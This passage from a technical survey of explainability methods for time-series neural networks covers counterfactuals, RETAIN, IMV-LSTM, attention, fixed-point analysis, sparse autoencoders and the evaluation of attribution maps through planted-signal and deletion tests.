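| M-CELS | 28% | 1% | 0.007 | 55% | 1% | 0.011 |
| TimeX++ | 94% | 13% | 0.121 | 94% | 13% | 0.124 |

No method is best on every measure. M-CELS makes tiny edits that usually fail to change the prediction. CONFETTI's edits do change it, but only barely, giving the target class an average probability of about 0.5, compared with 0.94 for TimeX++. TimeX++ changes less than a third as many cells as CoMTE but changes each one by about five times as much.

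On heartbeat recordings, which have one variable, CoMTE can only replace the entire series, so its explanation is another recording. TimeX++ changed 14% of the input values for the LSTM and 5% for the CNN, but reached the target class in only 77% and 85% of cases, respectively.

Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they say that their restriction guarantees meaningful changes, because a mask limits where the edits fall but not how abrupt they are. The paper measures how realistic the series are when it evaluates its attributions, but not when it evaluates its counterfactuals. It shows that the counterfactuals usually keep their new class when noise is added, but a large edit would do that whether or not it was realistic.

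Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) address realism more directly in *GenFacts* by generating the altered series with a network trained to reproduce real data. They report 18.7% better plausibility than earlier methods on radar gestures and handwritten letters, and the highest interpretability ratings in a human study.

Training a generator in advance also saves time later. TimeX++ needed 0.14 seconds for a set of epilepsy recordings that took CoMTE 23 seconds. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) likewise trains one reusable editing policy, using only the classifier's predictions.

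### Counterfactuals for forecasts

A forecast has no class to change, so the analyst sets a lower and an upper bound for the forecast at each horizon. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) introduced ForecastCF, which searches for past values that bring the forecast within these bounds. In each round, it finds the horizons where the forecast is still out of bounds, computes the gradient of the distance to the bounds with respect to the past values, and adjusts those values slightly to reduce that distance. It stops when the forecast is within bounds at every horizon or after 100 rounds.

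The altered series stays close to the original because the search starts there and takes small steps. The loss has no term for closeness. With the published settings, a reading can move by only about a tenth of its normalised range.

Wang and colleagues tested single-variable forecasts from a GRU and from WaveNet, which uses dilated convolutions like a TCN. One task was to forecast 8 hours of blood pressure from the previous 24 hours. In the table, validity is the share of forecast steps inside the band, and the other figure is the share of past readings left nearly unchanged.

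| Data | GRU: validity; unchanged | WaveNet: validity; unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 94%; 85% | 89%; 72% |
| Cash withdrawals | 100%; 35% | 100%; 65% |
| Banking series | 78%; 53% | 74%; 61% |
| Share prices | 69%; 90% | 93%; 76% |

Simply shifting the whole blood-pressure series brought only 55% of the GRU's forecast steps inside the band. But the bands were centred on each series' own median, which may have made them easy to reach. Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026) objected to such targets in *ConTex* and tested ForecastCF with bands that didn't depend on the input. ForecastCF's validity ranged from 32% to 85% over 16 combinations of dataset and forecaster, and was at most 62% on the cash-withdrawal data. None of the forecasters was recurrent or a TCN, so the change of targets may not explain the whole drop in validity.

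Voets and colleagues' own method, ConTex, trains a TCN to propose the edits. In all 16 combinations, it had higher validity than ForecastCF but also moved the inputs further. When they removed the part that encodes the target, validity on one task fell from 97% to 35%. Both measures of closeness improved, but a small change means little if it misses the target. Squared distance favored spread-out edits, as in the blood-pressure example. Using it instead of absolute distance cut the share of unchanged steps from 45% to 10%.

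An analyst may want to change only the variables that someone can control, such as advertising but not the weather. *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (Kinjo, 2025) leaves the target variable's history unchanged and adjusts the other variables over the last few steps. The method minimizes the squared distance between the forecast and the desired values, plus λ times the size of the adjustments. In tests on simulated data, raising λ made the adjustments smaller and left the forecast further from the desired values.

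One of these simulations also shows why averaging counterfactuals is risky. The target depended mainly on the squares of two variables, so a large rise or a large fall in either could increase it. An LSTM's counterfactuals changed the more influential variable by −0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. From the average alone, the variable would seem unimportant.

Kinjo also trained a GRU to predict monthly searches for sake from earlier searches for sake, Japanese cuisine and hot pot. The counterfactual raised searches for Japanese cuisine steadily and searches for hot pot mostly at the end. These changes would alter the GRU's prediction, but they don't support Kinjo's inference that promoting Japanese cuisine over a long period would increase sake sales. The data cover 61 months of searches and no sales, and a shared season or fashion could drive all three series.

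## Attention weights, separate memories and hidden states

With masking, Shapley values and counterfactual searches, an analyst changes the inputs and observes what happens to the output. The analyst can also examine the values the network computes in between, such as its attention weights or its hidden state. Some researchers have redesigned recurrent networks so that these values can serve as explanations, while others analyse the hidden states of ordinary networks after training.

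### RETAIN and its contribution formula

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, used recurrent networks only to compute weights, which their model then applies to the inputs. For a patient with T hospital or clinic visits, it works as follows:

1. It turns each visit's record into a list of numbers, u(t) = E x(t), where E is a learned matrix.
2. A recurrent network runs from the newest visit to the oldest and computes one softmax weight α(t) per visit.
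3. Another recurrent network, also running backwards, computes a list β(t) with one number between −1 and 1 for each entry of u(t).
4. The model adds up the weighted visits, c = Σ_t α(t) β(t) ⊙ u(t), and computes the score y = v·c + b.

Because u(t) is a weighted sum of the inputs, the score splits exactly into one term per input cell:

y = b + Σ_t Σ_i ω(i,t), with ω(i,t) = α(t) · [v·(β(t) ⊙ E_i)] · x(i,t),

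where E_i is the column of E for variable i.

Suppose each list has only one entry, v = 2, and each of two visits contains one diagnosis with x = 1. The older visit has α = 0.2, β = 0.9 and E = 2, so its diagnosis contributes 0.2 × 2 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.72. The newer visit has α = 0.8, β = −0.1 and E = 1, so its diagnosis contributes −0.16. Choi and colleagues suggest finding the influential visits from α alone, but here that would wrongly pick the newer visit, whose contribution is smaller in size.

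The sum is exact only while α and β stay fixed, but both depend on the inputs. If a diagnosis affects the prediction by changing the weight of another visit, the formula doesn't attribute that effect to the diagnosis. The all-to-signal rule for LSTM gates has the same weakness. RETAIN still mixes inputs, but in the weights rather than the values.

Choi and colleagues trained RETAIN to predict heart failure from 18 months of diagnoses, drugs and procedures, using 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who didn't. RETAIN's area under the ROC curve was 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for a two-layer GRU and 0.7900 for logistic regression. They did not compare it with an LSTM. RETAIN was slightly worse than the GRU at predicting the diagnoses of the next visit. Its top ten predictions included 67.7% of them, compared with 69.1% for the GRU.

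For one patient, the contribution scores were low for old skin problems and high for recent heart problems, as a doctor would expect. Reversing the order of the patient's visits lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%, so the model uses the order. Neither result tests whether the scores rank the inputs correctly.

### IMV-LSTM and separate memories

RETAIN takes the inputs out of the recurrent state. Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, left them in but gave each variable its own block of the state. The candidate for variable i is

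g_i(t) = tanh(W_i x(i,t) + U_i h_i(t−1) + b_i),

so it depends only on that variable's readings and its own past state.

Guo and colleagues built two versions of this network, IMV-LSTM. In IMV-Tensor, each variable also has its own gates, which amounts to running N small LSTMs side by side. In IMV-Full, every gate depends on all the variables, so a fall in blood pressure can open or close the gates of the heart-rate block and affect what it stores. Strictly, only IMV-Tensor's blocks each hold information from a single variable, although Guo and colleagues describe every block this way.

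The network combines the variables at the end, using what Guo and colleagues call mixture attention. For each variable, it takes a weighted average of the past states and uses this average and the latest state to make a separate forecast μ_i. It then computes a weight p_i for each variable, and the final forecast is Σ p_i μ_i. For example, if the forecast from pressure is 18 °C with a weight of 0.7 and the forecast from humidity is 22 °C with a weight of 0.3, the final forecast is 19.2 °C.

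A variable with a large weight p_i can still have little influence on the forecast. If μ_i stays near the target's average whatever the readings of variable i are, those readings hardly affect the forecast. The published importance scores partly account for this because they also depend on how well each variable's own forecast matched the true value. Like TempShap's scores, they therefore describe what made forecasts accurate, though as an average over the training data.

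The table gives the root mean squared error on four datasets. DUAL is an earlier recurrent forecaster with attention.

| Model | Air pollution, Beijing | Solar plant output | Room temperature | Nasdaq 100 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMV-Tensor | 24.29 | 156.3 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| IMV-Full | 24.47 | 157.3 | 0.015 | 0.27 |
| DUAL | 25.31 | 163.3 | 0.019 | 0.31 |
| RETAIN | 31.12 | 250.7 | 0.048 | 0.12 |
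| Boosted decision trees | 25.28 | 164.1 | 0.017 | 0.28 |

IMV-Tensor had the lowest error on all four. Guo and colleagues' results don't include a plain LSTM, so we can't tell from them how separating the memories affects accuracy. RETAIN did poorly on three of the four, which suggests that its good results on medical codes don't carry over easily to measured series.

To check the importance scores, Guo and colleagues kept the top-scoring half of the variables and retrained the network. IMV-Tensor's error on the solar data rose only from 156.3 to 157.6, compared with 162.0 when they chose the variables by correlation with the target. The scores are useful for selecting variables, but this result is only weak evidence about the original network, because the retrained one may use the remaining variables differently.

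Some of the rankings are also hard to believe. For room temperature, humidity received 34% of the importance and the room's own past temperature less than 2%, although a room's temperature hardly changes from one minute to the next. For the solar plant, wind speed ranked above sunlight. Guo and colleagues explain that wind cools the panels, but it is easy to find a plausible explanation for almost any ranking.

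### The dispute over attention weights

Many networks add attention to an ordinary LSTM, computing c = Σ_t α(t) h(t) and classifying the series from c. *Visual Reasoning of Feature Attribution with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Onishi et al., 2019) uses such a network to predict which customers will cancel a service, and takes α(t) as the importance of the events at step t.

One objection is that the hidden state h(t) already contains information from earlier inputs. If an LSTM stores a fall in blood pressure at hour 5 and the attention puts 90% of its weight on hour 30, the attention map highlights hour 30 even if the readings at that hour are irrelevant. Guo and colleagues add that the hidden state also mixes the variables, so attention weights are a biased measure of which variable mattered. Input-cell attention partly avoids these problems because it weights the raw measurements.

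Another objection is that very different weights can produce the same output. Suppose the hidden states for hours 1, 2 and 3 would give scores of 2, 1 and 0 on their own. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a total score of 1, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The first set marks hours 1 and 3 as important, while the second marks only hour 2. For a 48-hour stay, there are usually many alternatives, because the 48 weights only have to sum to one and produce the same score. Jain and Wallace raised this objection in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019).

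Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of other weights doesn't show that the network's own weights are uninformative, because a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They also argued that the network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in arbitrary weights creates a model that training would not produce. On this view, whether attention is informative depends on the task and the network. For example, if a network performs just as well with all its attention weights equal, its attention can't explain much.

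Results on time series fit this more moderate position. Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, tested a transformer's attention weights on four synthetic datasets with planted signals. On the four-variable SeqComb-MV, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.23, compared with 0.22 for random scores. Multiplying the attention by its gradient, which adds information about how attention affects the output, raised the area to 0.61. Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025), in *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, suggest that a learned bias towards certain positions may also make attention maps poor.

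Attention did better on hospital data in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, which compared it with other methods on four networks. Replacing the cells with the most attention changed the predictions more than replacing random cells did, from about twice as much on one network to over 20 times as much on two others. Integrated Gradients did better than attention on three of the four. Since these networks were mostly transformers, the results don't establish how informative attention is in an LSTM.

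### TimeSliver: a network that adds up its segments

Pandey and colleagues' own network avoids attention. TimeSliver computes a class score as a sum over short overlapping windows of the series, called segments:

1. A convolutional filter turns each segment k into a list of learned features, Q(k,j).
2. The network also sorts each variable's values into bins, such as low, medium and high, and records the share of the segment spent in each bin, Z(k,i). If the heart rate is high for 4 of a segment's 10 hours, that entry is 0.4.
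3. It multiplies the two and adds up over all segments, P(i,j) = Σ_k Z(k,i) Q(k,j).
4. A linear layer computes the class scores from P.

If g(i,j) is the weight of P(i,j) in a class score, segment k contributes exactly Σ_ij g(i,j) Z(k,i) Q(k,j). Pandey and colleagues explain the score with rescaled terms instead of these exact contributions, so that segments with large values don't dominate. For each pair (i,j), they separate the terms that raise the score from those that lower it, divide each term by the largest of its kind over all segments, and multiply the result by the size of g(i,j).

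Rescaling can hide large differences between segments. Suppose two entries of P both have a weight of 1, and three segments contribute 8, 4 and 0 through the first entry and 0, 0.1 and 0.2 through the second. Their exact total contributions are 8, 4.1 and 0.2, but after rescaling all three segments score 1.

Even so, the scores located planted signals very well. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve.

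| Method | FreqSum | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| TimeX++ | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

TimeSliver's scores explain TimeSliver itself, while TimeX++ and Integrated Gradients explained a convolutional network, so part of the difference may come from the networks rather than the methods. In a better-controlled comparison, replacing TimeSliver's bins with raw values lowered its map scores by 17% on average and left its accuracy unchanged.

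Its advantage nearly disappeared on real data. Pandey and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked time points and retrained several networks on them. When the networks classified sleep stages from brain recordings with up to a fifth of the points kept, average accuracy was 72.6% for the method, 71.2% for Integrated Gradients and 46.7% for random scores.

TimeSliver also classifies well, averaging 75.6% accuracy on 26 public multivariate datasets, compared with 74.3% for InceptionTime. But like SEA-Net, it scores only time steps, so it can't show which variable mattered.

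### The hidden state as a dynamical system

RETAIN, IMV-LSTM and TimeSliver require training a special network. Fixed-point analysis works on an ordinary recurrent network. It explains how the network stores information in general, instead of scoring one patient's measurements. It treats the network as a *dynamical system*, a rule that turns the state at one step into the state at the next.

Write the update as s(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t)). For an LSTM, the state s contains both the hidden state h and the memory c. A *fixed point* is a state s* that the update leaves unchanged as long as the input stays at some constant value x*. The analysis has four steps:

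1. Choose x*, usually zero.
2. Start from a state that the network reached on real data, and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise ‖F(s, x*) − s‖². Repeat this from many starting states.
3. At each fixed point, compute the matrix J of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one.
4. Find the eigenvalues of J. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a direction in which one step multiplies a small deviation by λ.

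After k steps, a deviation in that direction has shrunk to λᵏ of its original size. Its time constant, the number of steps it takes to shrink to 37%, is

τ = 1 / |ln|λ||.

For λ = 0.98, ln λ is −0.0202, so the network's memory decays with a time constant τ of 49.5 steps. In the hospital example, about 39% of a deviation from hour 1 would remain at hour 48.

This matches the earlier rule for forget gates, but the eigenvalues are more complete because J also includes the paths through the hidden state. Eigenvalues can also reveal cycles. A pair of complex eigenvalues that rotates the state by 15 degrees per step produces a 24-step cycle, which is one day in hourly data.

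*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) introduced the search for fixed points in trained recurrent networks and tested it on three artificial tasks. In one task, a network of 1,000 units had to store three on-or-off settings, eight possible combinations in all. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination, and most of the others were saddle points, which attract the state from most directions and push it away in one.

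They confirmed the role of a saddle point by varying an input pulse that normally switched the network from one combination to another. As they strengthened the pulse, the state passed closer to the saddle point and then switched. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the input and the network responded as the analysis predicted.

Another network had to output the average of the last two pulses. It stored the two numbers on a nearly flat sheet of *slow points*, where the state barely changes. Searching only for exact fixed points would have missed most of this sheet. Sussillo and Barak caution that they chose simple tasks and that the method may not help with more complex ones.

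Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to LSTMs, GRUs and two other recurrent designs that classify reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the fixed points lay roughly along a line. Positive words pushed the state towards one end and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. The average review had about 175 words, so the network could retain information from the first word nearly as well as from the last.

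In other words, the LSTM mostly kept a running count of positive and negative words. This description is simple even though the network's individual units look chaotic, but much of the simplicity may come from the task. A model that ignores word order was only 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the LSTM on Yelp reviews, and more accurate on film reviews. For tasks with more than two classes, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes something similar, except that N classes need N − 1 dimensions instead of a line.

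The linear description was off by about 10% when predicting one step ahead, and the errors built up over many steps. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. So the eigenvalues describe roughly how the network stores information, but the linearised model can't replace the network for predicting individual cases.

None of these studies analysed a network trained on measured series, where the input x* is harder to choose. An input of zero is close to a neutral word in a text model, but in standardised hospital data it means a patient whose readings are all average. The fixed points, and therefore the memory lengths, may be quite different for a patient whose blood pressure stays low, so an analyst should repeat the search with several realistic values of x*. The method doesn't apply to a TCN, which has no state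 to carry forward.

### Single units and learned dictionaries

Another way to study a hidden state is to examine its individual units. LSTMVis, a visual tool Strobelt and colleagues introduced in 2016, lets the user mark a stretch of a sequence and lists the units that stay active throughout it. It then searches the dataset for other stretches where the same units are active, so the user can see what the stretches have in common.

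Maheswaranathan and colleagues point out that most units have no clear meaning, and that those that do aren't necessarily more important to the network. One reason a unit may lack a clear meaning is that a network can spread a quantity over several units. For example, if one unit holds heart rate plus blood pressure and another holds heart rate minus blood pressure, heart rate is half their sum, although neither unit represents it alone.

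A *sparse autoencoder* looks for such combinations automatically. It learns a large dictionary of directions p_k and approximates each internal representation as Σ_k a_k p_k plus a constant, where only a few of the a_k are nonzero. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept. Researchers developed the approach mainly for language models, and in 2026 Mishra applied it to Chronos, a pretrained transformer forecaster.

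*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders* adapts the idea to intensive care. Each of its 1,280 concepts combines a small set of variables with up to four time windows. For example, a concept might represent low blood pressure and high doses of blood-pressure-raising drugs between hours 20 and 30. The autoencoder learns these concepts from a network whose weights stay fixed. A separate selector then picks the concepts that matter for each patient's prediction.

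The study used two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, to predict death, readmission and long stays. Four of the five networks it explained were transformers, and the fifth, HyMaTE, combined a transformer with Mamba, a linear recurrent design. The study did not explain any LSTMs or TCNs.

The table gives the average change in the prediction after replacing each of the top-ranked cells with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable. Higher values are better.

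| Network | Sparse autoencoder | Temporal Saliency Rescaling | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.007 |

The failure on STraTS matters most for recurrent and convolutional networks. The autoencoder needs a separate internal representation for each variable at each time, and the study attributes the failure to STraTS not preserving one. An ordinary LSTM or TCN mixes the variables in its first operation, so the method would probably do badly on those networks too. IMV-Tensor's separate blocks would in principle provide the representation the autoencoder needs.

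Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 concept labels, with average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. A language model had written the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that such a model can produce a fluent explanation from almost any source. When they removed the labels, concept-based explanations were no longer clearly better than those based on ordinary attribution maps.

The concepts' tidy structure also comes partly from the training objective, which rewards concepts that stay within one organ system. With this grouping and the time windows, 91.9% of the concepts' content was coherent in that sense, compared with 36.9% without them. Removing both hardly changed the faithfulness scores, so the structure makes the concepts easier to read but isn't evidence that the network itself organises information by organ system.

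## How explanations are tested, and what the tests show

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real patient, so every test relies on an assumption instead, and its result is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Planted signals

A planted-signal test assumes that the trained network uses the planted region. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) object in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* that a network may need only part of that region and may also use information outside it. If a network uses only 5 of 20 shifted readings to tell the classes apart, a map that marks only those 5 is faithful but scores poorly. Ismail and colleagues' accuracy threshold excludes networks that ignore the signal, but not those that use only part of it.

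Baer warns of another problem, *shortcuts*, which are unintended differences between the classes introduced when the data are generated. Suppose each series has 100 steps of noise around zero, and one class also has a rise of 3 over 20 steps. If the analyst then subtracts each series' own average, the other 80 steps fall by 0.6 in that class. A network can classify almost every series from those 80 steps alone. A faithful map would mark them, and the test would count this as an error. One way to detect a shortcut is to overwrite the planted region with noise after all other processing and train the same kind of network again. If the new network still beats chance, the classes differ outside that region.

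Baer's package, xaitimesynth, adds a feature to a background signal within a chosen window, and each variable can have its own background and feature. The package can also standardise the series, so users should check for the shortcut just described.

It offers eight ways to score a map, and they can give very different results for the same map. Suppose a map gives 1.1 to each of the 10 cells in the window and 1.0 to each of the 90 cells outside it. The 10 highest scores all lie in the window, so the map's rank accuracy is perfect. But the window holds only 11% of the total importance, barely more than the 10% it would hold in a flat map.

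Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, derive the correct explanation from the trained classifier instead of from the data. They start with artificial bird silhouettes made of parts such as wings and tails. They convert each silhouette into a single-variable series of up to 1,251 steps by recording the distance from the bird's centre to each point of its outline. They then remove one part from the picture, trace the outline again and use the change in the classifier's output as the part's true importance. The training data also include birds with missing parts, so the altered series are not off-distribution.

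No method came close to a perfect similarity score of 1. RISE, which masks random stretches of the series, scored 0.522, LIME scored 0.442, and KernelSHAP scored 0.007. The classifier combined random convolutional filters with a linear model, so the ranking may not hold for an LSTM or a TCN.

This approach avoids the problem of the network ignoring the planted signal, but it defines importance as the effect of removing one part at a time. If two parts carry the same information, both have a true importance of zero. Occlusion has the same problem. The definition also suits methods that remove stretches of the input, such as RISE. Removing a wing can also shorten the outline and move everything after it to an earlier time step. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre point fixed, but that doesn't prevent the shift.

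### Signals that no single reading carries

Some signals cannot be planted at a specific location in a series. Suppose heart rate rises and falls every 12 hours in one group of patients and every 8 hours in another. Heart rate passes through the same values in both groups, so no single reading can distinguish them.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, studied this problem with ten single-variable datasets built from sine waves. In four of them, the class depended on a short pattern in the series. In the other six, the classes differed in the waves' frequency, phase (how far a wave is shifted in time) or amplitude. The table gives each network's classification accuracy.

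| Network | Short pattern | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.4% | 97.5% | 51.6% | 99.8% |
| LSTM, saliency guided training | 82.4% | 90.8% | 53.5% | 91.6% |
| LSTM, input-cell attention | 93.1% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 100% |
| CNN | 62.2% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| CNN, saliency guided training | 87.2% | 96.1% | 96.5% | 100% |
| TCN | 74.4% | 96.1% | 98.4% | 99.8% |

The plain LSTM was close to guessing when the classes differed in phase, while the CNN and the TCN almost always classified correctly. But in Schröder and colleagues' results for short patterns, the LSTM was 11 percentage points more accurate than the TCN and 23 points more accurate than the plain CNN. This contradicts their conclusion that CNNs and TCNs are more reliable throughout.

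Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP were used to produce maps explaining these networks. The maps were not interpretable when the classes differed in a property of the waves. When that property was phase, this is little evidence against the LSTM's maps, because the LSTM had hardly learned the task. It is a limitation for the TCN, which had clearly learned the difference.

But a scattered map may be faithful, since a rhythm extends over the whole series. Schröder and colleagues recommend counterfactuals in such cases. In their examples, Native Guide's altered series correctly showed how the peaks differed in height or timing.

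Explanations can also score frequencies instead of time steps, as the Fourier layer does for relevance propagation. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends Integrated Gradients to any representation of the series that a differentiable function can convert back into the original. It also extends the method to complex numbers, which can represent both the amplitude and phase of a wave.

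### Deletion

On real data, researchers mostly rely on deletion tests. These rest on the assumption that the output or accuracy falls because the network has lost information, but replacement values unlike the training data can also cause the fall. *Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas) presents evidence that the most common deletion measure is misleading for time series.

The test result can also depend on the class. Suppose a network raises an alarm when it detects a spike, and the test replaces readings with the average. Replacing the spike in an alarm series changes the output a great deal, but replacing readings in a series without a spike changes almost nothing, even if the map is perfect. Baer cites studies that found systematic differences of this kind between classes.

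Jang and colleagues point out another problem with measuring accuracy instead of the output. If the network relies on a misleading coincidence in the training data, deleting the cells it relies on can improve its accuracy, so the test would penalise a map that correctly highlighted those cells. Measuring how much the prediction changes avoids this because it doesn't use the true labels.

An average can also hide differences between patients. An average fall of 0.4 could mean that every patient's score fell by 0.4, or that half fell by 0.8 and the rest didn't change. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore examines the whole distribution of falls as well as the average.

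Rankings differ, as expected with so many choices. *Don't get me wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods on six real datasets with five measures, and no method was consistently best. The ranking of TempShap, described earlier, also changed with how the test filled in deleted cells.

One response is to combine many versions of the test. AMEE, from the doctoral thesis *Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* (2025), uses several kinds of replacement and several "referee" classifiers. Its rankings agreed closely with the known answer on synthetic data and with experts' answers on selected real datasets. However, a referee that differs from the explained network shows whether the marked region is informative about the class, not whether that network used it.

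### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to address the problem of unrealistic inputs. ROAR deletes the highest-ranked inputs from both the training and the test data, trains a new network on what remains, and measures that network's accuracy. Because the new network is trained on series with deleted cells, the test series resemble its training data.

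But the retrained network may work differently from the original. Suppose the original network used only systolic blood pressure, and a faithful map marks it. Once those values are deleted, the retrained network can learn to use mean blood pressure instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct map scores poorly. As Turbé and colleagues note, retraining shows how much redundant information the data contain, not which inputs the original network used.

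The gaps can also reveal the class. If a map marks early hours for patients who died and late hours for survivors, deleting those hours leaves early gaps in one group and late gaps in the other. The new network can then classify patients by the position of the gaps.

Retraining is a sound test when the aim is to find a smaller set of useful inputs. In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) explained a fast classifier called Hydra, kept only the variables or time points that the explanations ranked highest, and trained slower classifiers on them. On real data, they removed 80% to 90% of the input with comparable accuracy. This shows the selected inputs are informative, whether or not the explanations describe Hydra correctly.

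### Preparing the network for deletion

To avoid retraining the network, Turbé and colleagues replace up to 80% of each series with random noise during the original training, in blocks of 1 to 7 steps. The deletion test uses the same kind of noise, so the network has already been trained on similar inputs.

A bidirectional LSTM, a CNN and a transformer were trained on three datasets: FordA (recordings from an automotive system), heart recordings (ECGs) and a synthetic set with six variables and 500 time steps. In the synthetic set, two randomly chosen variables each contain a 100-step burst of waves, and the class depends on whether the sum of the two frequencies exceeds a threshold. The network therefore has to combine information across time and variables.

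The test replaces the top-ranked cells and measures the relative fall in S, the predicted probability of the chosen class, as (S before − S after) / S before. A drop from 0.8 to 0.2 gives 0.75. The score is the area under the curve of these falls as the test replaces more cells, so a higher score is better.

| Method | Bi-LSTM: synthetic | Bi-LSTM: ECG | CNN: synthetic | CNN: ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
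| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.348 | 0.757 | 0.341 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.480 | 0.326 | 0.659 | 0.313 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.439 | 0.156 | 0.717 | 0.465 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 | 0.262 | 0.673 | 0.357 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.165 | 0.626 | 0.280 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.099 | 0.335 | 0.025 |
| Random scores | 0.302 | 0.088 | 0.312 | 0.047 |

Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset, but it is the slowest of the six methods. Among the faster methods, Integrated Gradients was best for the LSTM on all three datasets, and DeepSHAP was best for the CNN, so the choice of method should depend on the architecture.

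KernelSHAP did worse than random scores in four of the nine combinations. It also estimates Shapley values, so the problem is probably too few samples for the number of cells (3,000 in the synthetic data) rather than the use of Shapley values.

The size of the scores was less reliable than their order. Cells with 10% of the positive importance should account for 10% of the fall in the prediction, but no method matched this consistently. A user can reasonably read these maps as rankings, but not as shares of the predicted risk.

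Turbé and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a change in distribution can't explain the falls in their test. Training replaces random blocks, while the test replaces the cells that a map ranks highest, and those may form patterns that random blocks rarely produce. The approach also requires training the model this way from the start. A hospital that wanted to test an LSTM already in use would have to train another one, which might rely on different inputs.

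### When positive and negative effects cancel

Jang and colleagues found a different fault in deletion tests. When a test removes many cells at once, their opposing effects can cancel out, so a poor map can score better than a correct one. Suppose a network starts from a risk of 0.50, and four readings change it by +0.20 (A), −0.20 (B), +0.05 (C) and +0.05 (D), for a final risk of 0.60. A correct map ranks A and B highest, while a poor map ranks C and D highest. Removing the correct map's top two readings leaves the risk at 0.60, while removing the poor map's top two lowers it to 0.50.

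| Top two readings | Risk after each removal | Change from start to end | Sum of the single changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (correct) | 0.60 → 0.40 → 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C and D (poor) | 0.60 → 0.55 → 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Comparing only the start and the end favours the poor map, because the effects of A and B cancel. Jang and colleagues therefore remove cells one at a time and add up the changes. Their *Cumulative Prediction Difference*, the removal score behind the earlier comparison of TIMING with Integrated Gradients, is

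CPD(x) = Σ ‖F(x↑_k) − F(x↑_{k+1})‖₁, summed over k = 0 to K − 1,

where x↑_k is the series without the k cells that have the largest absolute scores, F is the list of class probabilities, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes over all classes. With two classes, each change in risk counts twice, so the correct map scores 0.80 and the poor one 0.20. Higher is better.

The companion measure, *Cumulative Prediction Preservation*, starts from the other end of the ranking:

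CPP(x) = Σ ‖F(x↓_k) − F(x↓_{k+1})‖₁, summed over k = 0 to K − 1,

where x↓_k is the series without the k cells that have the smallest absolute scores. Lower is better, since unimportant cells should hardly affect the output. With K = 2, the correct map in the example scores 0.20 and the poor map 0.80.

The table shows results for a GRU that predicts death in MIMIC-III. The middle column gives the share of predictions that stayed the same after the test removed the top 10% of cells all at once. A lower share is better. "Signed" means the test ranks the cells with the largest positive scores first, and "unsigned" means it ignores the sign.

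| Method | Predictions unchanged, 10% removed at once | CPD, 50 cells removed one by one |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |

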